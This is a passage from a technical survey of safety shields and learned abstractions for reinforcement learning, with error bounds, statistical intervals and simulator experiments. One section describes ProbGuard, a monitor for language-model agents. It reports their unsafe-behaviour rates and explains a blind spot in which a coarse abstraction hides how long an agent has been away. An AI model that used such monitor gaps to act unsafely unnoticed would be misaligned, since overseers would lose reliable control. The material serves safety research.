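- The function is smooth in a specific sense. The user chooses a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Each component of the function must belong to the function space that the kernel defines, and its norm there must stay below a known limit.
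- There are finitely many actions, and independent samples of single steps are available.

Without bounds on the noise, no guarantee could hold forever, because a large enough disturbance would eventually push the system out of any bounded region.

The method has five steps:

1. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, learns the function from the samples. A neural network transforms its inputs to make the predictions more accurate. Under the smoothness assumption, the prediction error stays below a computable limit with probability at least 1 − δ.
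2. The program divides the state space into cells and predicts which region each cell can reach under each action and noise piece.
3. It turns these regions into intervals. For the lower limit it first shrinks the target cell by the possible prediction error, and for the upper limit it enlarges the target. The intervals therefore cover noise, cell width and learning error together.
4. It combines the interval MDP with the automaton for the safety property.
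5. Starting with all actions permitted, it computes the highest violation probability that the permitted actions could cause against the worst adversary. It deletes actions for which this value reaches p and repeats the calculation until nothing changes.

The intervals also account for the probability δ that the error bound fails. This treats failure as a new random event at each step, although for a given data set the bound either holds or does not.

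If a policy uses only the remaining actions and starts in a cell whose final value is below p, it violates the property with probability below p. Reed and Lahijanian state this for policies that take the same action throughout a cell. The induction also works for an agent that reacts to its exact position, because the calculation uses the worst permitted action and the worst distribution at every step.

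This shield limits the risk of a whole run, but it also rules out many safe policies. Suppose an action causes a violation with probability 0.04 and otherwise changes nothing, and p is 0.05. Using the action once is safe, but using it twice has a risk of 0.078, so the program deletes it. A violation budget can allow the action at most once, which a fixed list of actions for each state cannot do.

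Reed and Lahijanian first tested the method on a two-dimensional system, with p = 0.05 and 1,000 samples per action. In the hardest of three environments, an agent that got wet had to stay away from a charging station for three steps unless it visited a drying area first. Each abstraction took about 16 minutes to build and each shield less than a second. For each environment they simulated 1,000 steps from a million random starting points and found no violations.

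The larger test used a simulated satellite with 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun, sending data and photographing targets. The model used six variables, including battery power, wheel speed and rotation rates, and 125,000 samples per action. A state was unsafe if power fell below 20% or the wheels turned too fast. The property required the satellite to stay safe for the next two one-minute steps. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the 51,450 abstract states. In another 20.4%, no action came with a guarantee, and the remaining states are probably the unsafe ones. Building the abstraction took 17 hours, and computing the shield took under five minutes. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random for ten orbits. All of them failed well before the end without the shield, and none failed with it.

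These runs lasted ten low orbits, roughly 15 hours or 900 steps, but the proof covers only two steps ahead and does not ensure that a verified action will still exist later. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, their program found no safe action. They suspect the choice of variables is the cause, since the model includes the wheels' speeds but not their direction. That choice also casts doubt on the proof's assumption that the next state is a function of the model's six variables plus independent noise. A satellite has thousands of interacting variables, and the assumption fails if the omitted ones influence those six.

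*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds intervals from data under a simpler assumption, a known upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how fast a function's output can change with its input. If it is 2 and a cell is 0.1 wide, any two points in the cell have outcomes at most 0.2 apart, ignoring noise. The noise distribution may be unknown, but someone still has to supply the limit. Samples alone cannot confirm it, because the function could change sharply between them.

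### Adding up one-step errors

An ordinary MDP with one number per transition is easier to solve than a model with intervals, but using it requires a bound e on its one-step error. This error is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that for every concrete state and action, the model's distribution over next abstract states is within e of the true one, and that the labels are correct.

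Take a policy that looks only at the abstract history. Let c_k be its probability of a violation within k further steps in the concrete system, and u_k the corresponding probability in the model. They differ by at most k·e. With no steps left, both depend only on the label, so they are equal. With k steps left, after action a in concrete state s with abstract state ξ, the difference is

Σ P(s, a, s′) [c_{k−1}(s′) − u_{k−1}(ξ′)] + Σ [P(s, a, ξ′) − P̂(ξ, a, ξ′)] u_{k−1}(ξ′).

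In the first sum, ξ′ is the abstract state of s′. In the second, P(s, a, ξ′) is the true probability of moving from s into ξ′, and P̂ is the model's estimate. The first sum is at most (k − 1)·e, by the claim for k − 1 steps. The second is at most e, because u lies between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the violation probabilities therefore differ by at most T·e. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the difference is at most 0.1.

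No general argument can give a much tighter bound. For example, if the model contains no violations and the real system fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance of a failure within 100 steps is 0.095.

A similar bound covers every policy that a budget-based shield permits, including those that use details the abstraction discards. Budgets lie between 0 and 1, so an error of e in the probabilities can raise the expected next budget by at most e. After T steps, the expected budget and the violation probability are both at most p + T·e.

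This error term quickly uses up a strict limit. If p is 0.05 and the error term is 0.1, even a policy with no risk in the model is not proven safe. For the larger Pacman map, with its limit of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, e would have to be below 0.00001.

For the cart, a model that uses the midpoint of each cell has a one-step error of up to half the cell width. Keeping the total error over 100 steps at 0.01 requires 10,000 cells, each 0.2 millimetres wide. With intervals, two cells were enough to prove complete safety. The sum T·e allows for the worst case, in which the largest error occurs in every step and always makes a violation more likely. Intervals keep the error at the transitions where it arises, so it matters only if it can lead to a violation. Gracia and Lahijanian also consider guarantees more conservative when the error stays outside the model.

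### Runs without a fixed end

For runs that never end, the error term T·e grows without limit. A better proof could not avoid this, because the approximate model may omit a tiny constant risk per step that eventually leads to a violation.

One way to avoid the factor T is to show that runs end on their own. If they take at most H steps on average under every permitted policy, e·H can replace T·e. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) use such an H to bound the reward that a shield with an inaccurate model can lose. Their H is the expected time until a run either violates the property or reaches a part of the system where it will always remain safe. Their general formula for H grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten states of the combined model and a probability parameter of 0.1, it gives 100 billion steps, so a useful bound requires knowledge of the particular system.

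Discounting also makes the sum finite. If a violation after t steps counts only γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, the total error is at most γe / (1 − γ), or 99e for γ = 0.99. But late violations then hardly count, so a policy that is certain to fail after 350 steps has a discounted violation probability of only 0.03.

The third option is to rule out dangerous transitions completely. In the cart's two-cell model, the probability of falling off after the right push has an upper limit of 0, so the cart stays safe forever even though the intervals for the other transitions are as wide as possible.

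### Distances between states

Allowing a small one-step error also relaxes the definition of bisimulation. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020) calls a map an approximate bisimulation with errors ε_R and ε_T if merged states differ by at most ε_R in their rewards and ε_T in their distributions over next abstract states. The distance between distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so ε_T = 0.002 corresponds to e = 0.001. The reward error ε_R does not matter for safety alone.

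A fixed threshold does not determine which states to merge. For example, cart positions 0.1 and 0.2 may be within the threshold, and so may 0.2 and 0.3, while 0.1 and 0.3 are not. The same threshold also applies to all differences, whether or not they can lead to a violation.

A bisimulation metric avoids both problems by giving each pair of states a distance, which is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a version for a fixed policy, based on work by Josée Desharnais and colleagues. States with different labels have distance 1. For states with the same label,

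d(s, t) = γ W(P(s), P(t)),

where P(s) and P(t) are the distributions over next states under that policy. W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other if moving probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v) per unit. The distance appears on both sides of the equation, and exactly one function satisfies it.

Suppose state A leads to a violation with probability 0.1, state B does so with probability 0.3, and both otherwise lead to the same permanently safe state. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a probability of 0.2 between "safe" and "violation", which are a distance of 1 apart. With γ = 0.99, the bisimulation distance between A and B is therefore 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Let C always lead to A, and D always to B. If A and B are separate abstract states, the one-step distributions of C and D have a total variation distance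 of 1, the largest possible. The bisimulation distance between C and D is only 0.196, because A and B are similar. The discounted violation probabilities of two states never differ by more than their bisimulation distance, but computing that distance exactly is usually infeasible for a continuous system.

Control theorists often compare the states themselves. *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees* (2022) uses stochastic bisimulation functions, which assign a number to each pair of a concrete and an abstract state. A small number means the two states are close together, and the number's expected value after one step must be bounded. A safety proof can then require the model to stay some distance from unsafe states. If the expected gap between cart and model is 1 centimetre, the probability of a gap of at least 20 centimetres is at most 0.05, by Markov's inequality.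 So if the model stays at least 20 centimetres from both ends of the track, the real cart is on the track at that moment with probability at least 0.95. A guarantee for a whole run needs a further argument, because the gap could become too large at any step. Gracia and Lahijanian describe such functions as more conservative than finite abstractions and often limited to runs of bounded length.

Some current shields leave this step open. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) includes a task in which an aircraft must stay aligned with a runway. The model combines five values for the aircraft's sideways position with three for its heading and adds a failure state, giving 16 states. The safety theorems apply to this finite model. The paper suggests adding the discretisation error as a further term, but does not work out how to do this for any particular method.

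### Learned latent models

The methods so far start with a grid or some other map that a person has chosen. Delgrange and colleagues let a neural network learn the map. They take a trained policy for an unknown continuous environment and use its experience to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressed form, a short string of bits, serves as the abstract or "latent" state. Training also produces a simplified copy of the policy that takes only the latent state as input, along with transition probabilities between latent states. A standard verification program can check this copy in the latent model.

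Let L be the average total variation distance between the model's prediction and the true distribution over next latent states. Their 2021 theorem says that the discounted probability of reaching a violation differs between the latent model and the real environment by at most γL / (1 − γ) on average. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The environment is ergodic, which means that every policy settles into a stable long-run pattern of visits. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this.
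- The latent state preserves the labels. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving bits for them.
- Both averages are over the states that the simplified policy visits in the long run.

The last point makes the bound much weaker than one with a maximum error e. L could be 0.001 because the error is tiny everywhere, or because the prediction is completely wrong in a dangerous state that accounts for one step in a thousand. The theorem also has a version for two particular states with the same latent state, but it multiplies the bound by the sum of the inverses of the two states' frequencies. If each state accounts for one step in a thousand, that factor is 2,000.

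Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training and tested it on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The policies they obtained performed about as well as the originals. Multiplying their error estimates by 99, as the bound requires for γ = 0.99, gives the following results:

| Task | Latent states | Upper estimate of L | Bound on the difference | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
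|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds constrains the real failure rate. The values in the last column are correct for the latent models but are not guarantees for the full system. A bound of 0.1 would require an L of about 0.001. The true errors may be smaller than the estimates, because the estimation method counts every uncertain prediction as partly wrong. For example, a model that correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would receive an error of 0.5.

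Even if its error were small, the latent model could not serve as the basis for a shield. Delgrange and colleagues state that the guarantees are "only valid for" the simplified policy. That policy may differ from the one that gathered the training data, so they add a training term that brings their long-run behaviour closer together. Any other policy may visit states where the model is inaccurate. For example, if the original policy always keeps the cart near the centre of the track, its data contain almost nothing about the ends, where an agent in training may well go. A limit on the largest error over all states would cover every policy, but Delgrange and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that this error is often infeasible to measure.

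### Why preserving value does not preserve safety

Other abstractions preserve only the best achievable reward, not the transition probabilities. Majeed and Hutter (2021), in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*, allow environments in which the next observation depends on the whole history. They merge histories that have nearly the same optimal value, the same optimal action and the same set of nearly optimal actions. They then plan in a surrogate MDP whose transition probabilities are weighted averages over the merged histories. The best policy for the surrogate is nearly optimal in the original environment, even if the true process on the abstract states is not Markov.

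With four actions, γ = 0.9 and an error parameter of 0.01, any environment can be compressed to at most 1.28 million abstract states. Hutter's earlier bound for the same values is 1.6 × 10^17 states.

The requirement about nearly optimal actions is necessary. Hutter had hoped that similar values and a shared optimal action would be enough, but Jan Leike found a counterexample. Small errors in the averages can make a different action look best, and that action may be very bad after some of the merged histories.

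None of the conditions involves violations. Suppose "go" earns 1 and "wait" earns nothing after each of two histories. "Go" is harmless after the first history but causes a violation with probability 0.2 after the second. The two histories have the same optimal value and action, so the abstraction may merge them even with an error of 0. If the first history has 95% of the weight in the average, the risk of "go" in the surrogate is 0.01, which is one-twentieth of the real risk after the second history.

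Subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward does not prevent this. If "go" earns a reward of 3 after the second history and the penalty is 10, the expected value of "go" is 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1, the same as for the harmless action after the first history. The abstraction may still merge the two histories because the higher reward offsets the risk.

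## Statistical guarantees: abstract models learned from samples

An abstract model needs transition probabilities, which even a good observation map does not supply. In Pacman, for example, an engineer can easily see that the coins don't affect the ghost, but may have to watch the ghost to learn how often it turns left. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume in their 2026 paper that the transition probabilities are unknown and that a simulator can produce sample transitions. They use these samples to learn a robust MDP on the abstract states, then compute the shield from it.

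### From counts to intervals

In the alternative streaming task, suppose the simulator takes the action "fast" 1,000 times at danger level 19, and the level rises in 800 cases. The true probability is probably close to 0.8, but it could be somewhat higher or lower. A Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, collects the values that fit the data reasonably well. If an outcome occurs k times in N samples and the interval may miss the true probability with a chance of at most τ, the limits are as follows:

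- The lower limit is the probability at which k or more occurrences would have a chance of τ/2. If k is 0, the lower limit is 0.
- The upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of τ/2. If k equals N, the upper limit is 1.

Software computes both limits using the inverse distribution function of the beta distribution, B⁻¹. The lower limit is B⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1) and the upper limit is B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k). For k = 800, N = 1,000 and τ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.774 to 0.824.

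The whole model needs such an interval for every transition. The streaming abstraction has 2,222 states, two actions and at most three next danger levels for each state and action, so it has up to 13,332 transitions. If each interval had a 5% chance of being wrong, several hundred could be wrong at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. If each of the ψ transitions has an interval with a chance τ of being wrong, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 95% confidence in the whole model, τ has to be 0.05 / 13,332, or about 0.000004.

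That is a much stricter demand, but it only makes the interval a little more than twice as wide. For "fast" at level 19, the 1,000 samples might give this result:

| Danger level | Count | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 20 | 800 | 0.737 to 0.854 |
| Stays at 19 | 100 | 0.062 to 0.150 |
| Falls to 18 | 100 | 0.062 to 0.150 |

With 10,000 samples and the same proportions, the first interval would shrink to between 0.781 and 0.818.

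The learned robust MDP allows every probability distribution within these intervals. The shield then works as before, with an adversary who picks the worst distribution. If two steps remain and the violation budget is 0.5, level 20 can now receive at most 0.5 / 0.854, or about 0.585, compared with 0.625 when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty also compounds over time. If "slow" raised the level 400 times in 1,000 samples, its upper limit is 0.473. The lowest risk the shield can guarantee from level 19 with two steps left is then 0.473 × 0.473, or about 0.22, although the true value is 0.16.

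The choice of interval also affects how many samples are needed. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that earlier work mostly used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same width whether an outcome is common or rare. For the 100 cases in the table, it would give 0.019 to 0.181. They also use the structure of the model. For example, an action with only one possible successor needs no interval, so its share of the allowed error probability can go to other transitions. Better intervals and structural improvements like this one together cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

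### What the learned shield guarantees

The soundness theorem for unknown MDPs requires that, for every abstract state and action, the true distribution over next abstract states lies in the learned set. If it does, and the shield's upper bound on the risk in the initial state is at most p, then every policy the shield permits violates the property in the real system with probability at most p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this by reducing it to their theorem for known robust MDPs. They construct an imaginary concrete system in which an adversary chooses the probabilities of the next abstract states from the learned sets. Within each abstract state, the concrete states keep their real proportions. The learned model is the exact quotient of this system, and the real system is the case where the adversary always chooses the true probabilities. A shield that is sound against every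 adversary is therefore sound for the real system.

The 95% confidence applies to the sampling. Suppose 100 laboratories each collect their own samples and build their own Pacman shield with p = 0.05. On average, at least 95 of them obtain intervals that contain all the true probabilities, and every policy their shields permit meets the ghost in at most 5% of episodes. The other laboratories have no guarantee. Their shields may still be safe, because an interval can miss the true probability in a harmless direction. But an unsafe shield can exceed the 5% limit in every later experiment, because it keeps using the same flawed intervals.

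One can combine the two percentages only for a single episode after a fresh round of sampling. The chance of a collision is then at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. This figure is an average over laboratories, so it does not apply to any particular shield.

The guarantee also does not cover data collection. Taking a thousand samples for each of the 4,444 state-action pairs in the streaming task requires 4.4 million steps, including risky actions next to the danger limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine an engineer would need existing records or some other protection during sampling.

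### Sampling until the shield works

With few samples, the intervals may be so wide that no policy looks safe enough, and the shield cannot operate. Collecting more data until it can may invalidate the intervals, because a Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, and here the sample size depends on the data.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which a single action succeeds with unknown probability and a program recomputes a confidence interval for that probability as new samples arrive. The observed frequency fluctuates and eventually strays further from the true probability than the interval allows. A stopping rule that happens to stop at such moments returns a wrong interval every time, even though each interval was valid for its own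 sample size. They found that most earlier methods for learning MDPs in repeated rounds used the full error allowance in every round, which invalidates the methods' proofs.

A simple fix is to divide the allowed error probability among the rounds, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once. These also take advantage of the overlap in data between successive rounds, which share most of their samples. Their program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

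### Transitions that never appear in the data

If a transition never occurs in N samples, the lower limit on its probability is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). The upper limit shrinks as N grows but never reaches 0, so no amount of data can rule the transition out.

If nobody knows which transitions are possible in Pacman, any of the 4,624 abstract states might follow any other under each of the five actions, which makes 107 million possible transitions. After 20,000 samples of an action without a jump into a collision, the upper bound on the probability of that jump is still about 0.0011. The adversary can give the jump this probability at every step, so the worst-case risk exceeds the limit of 0.05 after 47 steps, whatever the agent does.

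One solution is to know the graph, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. An engineer who knows that the figures move at most one cell per step can set the probability of any longer move to 0.

The other solution is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower limits on the observed outcomes' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other outcome is possible. In the streaming task the smallest probability is 0.1, so the sum has to exceed 0.9. With an unknown graph and the proportions from the table, the sum is about 0.83 after 1,000 samples and about 0.94 after 10,000, so only the larger sample is enough.

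The value of p_min has to come from outside the data. If the real system contains a transition with probability 0.001, a check with p_min = 0.1 can pass even though that transition never appeared in the samples. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that can be tossed forever. The chance of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise. No finite series of tails can show which is true, so some assumption of this kind is necessary for runs without a fixed end.

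### Three sources of lost return

The near-optimality theorem limits how much reward the learned shield can cost compared with the best safe policy of the real system. It requires conditional determinism. For discounted rewards between −Z and Z, the limit is still 2Zε / (1 − γ), but the error is now

ε = ε_β + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ) + γ^T

for whichever number of steps T makes the sum smallest.

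The term ε_β is the error from stopping the risk calculation early, as for a known model.

The fraction is the share of runs in which a cautious policy replaces the best real policy to account for uncertainty in the learned model. Here η is the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any distribution in its learned set, and Δ is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the two models. The learned model may overestimate the best real policy's risk by up to Tη + Δ. The proof compensates by mixing that policy with the cautious one, whose worst-case risk is at least κ below the limit p.

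The last term arises because errors in the model add up over time. The proof therefore uses a policy that follows the original one for only T steps and then switches to the one with the lowest worst-case risk. All rewards after the switch may be lost, but discounting reduces their weight to γ^T. A later switch makes this term smaller and the fraction larger.

The bound is too loose for practical planning. In the streaming task with 1,000 samples per state and action, η is about 0.07. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, ε is above 0.99 even if ε_β and Δ are 0, so the theorem allows a loss of nearly the whole range between the lowest and highest possible returns. Reducing η to 0.0001 would bring ε down to 0.28, but would take more than 500 million samples for every state and action. The theorem proves that the loss disappears as the learned model approaches the true one, but only experiments can show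 how quickly this happens in a given task.

### Intervals do not test the observation map

All these results assume that the observation map is valid, so that each abstract state-action pair has one true distribution. The intervals measure the sampling error in estimating that distribution, but do not test whether it exists.

Suppose an engineer uses the invalid merge of danger levels 19 and 20 and samples "fast" 500,000 times from each level. About 400,000 of the million samples lead to a violation, all of them from level 20. The interval for the merged state then runs from about 0.398 to 0.402, and more data would only narrow it around 0.4, which is wrong for both levels. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the map is valid and do not test it. They note that the samples can come from a simulator of the abstraction alone. In that case the engineer could not detect a bad merge from the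 data even in principle, because the simulator already contains it.

If the concrete states are accessible, one can check a merge by grouping the samples by concrete state and comparing the intervals for their violation probabilities. If level 20 leads to a violation in 800 of 1,000 samples and level 19 in none, the intervals are far apart and the merge is invalid. If the intervals overlap, the states may still differ, and the check only limits by how much. For example, two intervals from 0.737 to 0.854 allow a gap of up to 0.117. Spot checks can refute a map, but proving it valid would require testing all the concrete states behind each abstract state. In Pacman, these include up to 268 million arrangements of coins, so a complete test would need the enumeration that the abstraction avoids.

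### Learning which histories to merge

Automata learning makes comparisons of this kind while it builds the model. It starts with a tree of all the histories the agent has experienced and merges those that seem to have the same future.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, do this for systems without hidden randomness, where the agent's action and the environment's observed action together determine the outcome. Two histories must therefore be kept separate if the data contain even one contradiction, in which the same further actions lead to different outputs. The standard algorithm merges histories whenever it finds no contradiction. Early in training it has little data and finds few contradictions, so it merges too much, and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues allow a merge only if the data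 also contain a sufficiently long continuation that both histories share. Their shield treats actions the agent has never tried as safe, so that exploration can continue.

Their theorem guarantees safety if the learned automaton reproduces every output of the real system. The automaton eventually does this if the agent keeps exploring all permitted actions and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. Until then, the agent can still cause violations, and the theorem gives no upper bound on the number of samples needed.

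In seven benchmarks with 30 training runs each, dynamic shielding led to fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than either unshielded learning or an earlier method for unknown systems. Compared with unshielded learning, it reduced these episodes by about 77% in a car race, but by only 20% in a grid world with a second robot, where 5,623 remained. Shielding raised the finished controllers' share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100% in a taxi task, but lowered it from 80% to 73% in the grid world. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield generalised too far there and blocked useful exploration. Shielding also added as much as two and a half hours of computing time.

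When outcomes are random, the same history can continue in different ways, so a single contradiction doesn't show that two histories lead to different states. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the algorithm IOALERGIA, which merges two histories if a statistical test finds no significant difference in the frequencies of the observations that follow. The test can err in both directions, and with little data it tends to miss real differences. The learned model converges to the correct one as the data grow without limit, but there is no guarantee for a finite sample.

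The test also cannot detect when the observation map hides a dangerous detail that the agent sees. It compares different abstract histories, but all concrete histories that map to the same abstract history share one place in the tree, so the algorithm never compares them with each other. The test can still show that the shield needs to remember more of the past.

Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds with pits. The agent saw its coordinates, while the shield saw only the type of terrain and any adjacent pits. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learned a new model and computed a new shield that looked two steps ahead. The results depended on the layout:

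| Layout | Effect of the learned shield |
|---|---|
| Zigzag path between pits | None in the three smallest worlds; in the next three, agents reached the goal after about half as many episodes |
| Slippery shortcuts | Hardly any at any size |
| Walls | None in the three smallest worlds; fewer violations and better results in the larger ones |

In the largest zigzag and wall worlds, unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. The number of violations in the largest zigzag world varied widely between shielded runs until the end, perhaps because some learned models did not include relevant dangers. In the three smallest wall worlds, the learned model had more states than the grid. Dropping the coordinates made the observations ambiguous, and the algorithm split states by their history to resolve this, so an abstraction that discards too much can make the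 learned model larger.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues find that most shields built on learned dynamics still lack finite-sample guarantees, including a 2025 shield that relies on learned latent representations.

### Monitoring language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies learned abstractions to agents that plan their actions with a language model. An expert chooses a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and their truth values form the abstract state. ProbGuard estimates from recorded runs how often each abstract state follows another. It then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

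The model is a Markov chain without actions, so its probabilities depend on how the agent behaved in the recordings. Unlike the model behind a shield, it can become wrong when the agent's behavior changes, including when the agent responds to a warning from the monitor.

To account for transitions that never occurred in the recorded runs, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. For the household tasks, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the estimated safety probability is within 0.1 of the true one would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task, so their results are experimental evidence and do not come with this guarantee.

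The agent in these tasks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without the monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of the tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behavior to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behavior to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%. In a separate test with a driving simulator, the monitor gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.7 it raised an alarm in every safe run. The longest advance warning, 38.7 seconds, came at the 0.7 threshold.

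Wang and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. Their stove example contains such an error. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, but the abstract state records only whether the time limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago share the same abstract state, so the monitor gives both the same probability of staying safe.

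## Training experiments in simulators

The theorems guarantee safety if the shield's model is correct, but their bounds on lost reward are too loose to predict how well a shielded agent will perform. Researchers measure this performance by training agents in simulators, where they can also train an unshielded agent for comparison because its crashes do no harm.

### Six environments with sampled probabilities

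In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shield on two versions each of media streaming, Pacman and a grid world with bombs. In the grid world, a robot moves on a 15-by-15 board. It scores a point each time it enters a coloured goal region, then restarts from a random starting cell. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of being a different action from the one the robot chose. The first version forbids touching a bomb, while the second allows it if the robot then reaches a medic in time.

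| Environment | States in the model | Permitted violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | 2,222, reduced from 44,440 | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid world | 225 | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid world with medic rule | 4,950, including the automaton | 0.01 |
| Pacman | 4,624, reduced from up to 1.2 trillion | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624, reduced from up to 1.2 trillion | 0.5 |

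The researchers themselves chose which details to drop, based on the rules of each task. They removed the coins from both Pacman games and the buffer level from the alternative streaming task. They describe no reduction for the other three environments, so only half of the experiments involve an abstraction.

They compared four shields in each environment:

1. The first shield knows the true transition probabilities and uses the method from 2025.
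2. The second uses the same method but treats the frequencies observed in the samples as exact probabilities. These are called point estimates.
3. The third is the robust shield, with intervals around the estimates and a known list of possible transitions.
4. The fourth is the robust shield without that list. It infers the possible transitions from the data and a known minimum probability.

The last three used 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, and the intervals had a joint confidence of 95%. In every case the agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

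With few samples, the robust shields sometimes could not operate, for example in slippery Pacman. When they did operate, the measured violation rates stayed within the limit. At small sample sizes, the shields were overcautious, which kept violations far below the limit but reduced the reward. As more samples narrowed the intervals, the reward approached that of the shield with known probabilities.

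Agents using the shields built on point estimates often achieved a high reward with little data, for example in Pacman, but they frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

### Why point estimates fail

In the grid world, a robot that chooses to stay next to a bomb slips onto it with probability 0.025. Ten samples contain no slip 78% of the time, and the shield then treats staying as harmless. After ten samples without a slip, the robust shield's interval for the slip probability still extends to about 0.7, so that shield treats staying as extremely dangerous. If 500 of 20,000 samples are slips, the interval runs from roughly 0.020 to 0.030, and the two shields nearly agree.

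The errors of point estimates also do not cancel out, because the shield searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose a state has five actions, each with a true risk of 0.1, and the program samples each action ten times. There is an 88% chance that at least one action shows no violations. The program then estimates that the agent can escape without any risk and lets it enter the state freely, although every action there has a risk of 0.1.

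### What 45 episodes can show

In the 2026 study, the researchers ran 15 episodes per evaluation and repeated every experiment with three random seeds, giving 45 episodes across the seeds. That is too few to confirm Pacman's 5% limit, because even with no collisions, the true rate could be as high as 6.4% at the 95% confidence level. Confirming the limit would take 59 episodes without a collision, and confirming the medic rule's 1% limit would take 299 without a violation. In a single evaluation, one collision in 15 episodes already gives a rate of 6.7%.

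The plotted values average the results over training, which adds more episodes. This pooling is valid for testing a sound shield because the theorem covers every policy the agent tries during training. However, the plots show only the average and standard deviation, which do not give an upper limit on the true violation rate. Three seeds also provide at most three independent data sets for each sample size. If the intervals were wrong in 30% of data sets instead of 5%, they would still be right in all three about a third of the time.

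The evidence is stronger for the four environments with a limit of 50%, where the sampling error of 45 episodes is about 7 percentage points. Showing that a shield fails is also easier than showing that it works. If the collision rate in Pacman were 5%, the probability of seven or more collisions in 45 episodes would be below 1%. The experiments can therefore show that the point-estimate shields are unsafe, but the case for the robust shields at strict limits depends on the proof.

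### Known probabilities against learned caution

In their 2025 experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gave the shield the true safety dynamics and compared it with plain PPO, which ignores safety, and with algorithms that have to learn to avoid violations. Of these, PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update so that the expected violations stay near the limit.

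| Environment | States | Longest episode | Training steps | Permitted violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.001 |
| Small bomb grid world | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 0.05 |
| Large bomb grid world | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.01 |
| Pacman | More than 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01 |

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. These runs test strict limits better than the 2026 evaluations do. Ten Pacman training runs contain at least 5,000 episodes, in which a 1% limit allows about 50 collisions on average.

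In the grid worlds and the bridge environment, where the highest possible reward is 1, the shielded agent's final reward was at or close to 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO. The difference was large only in the bridge environment, where the shortest route goes straight towards the goal past lava. Plain PPO found this route at once, while the shielded agent had to find a route across the bridge or around the lava.

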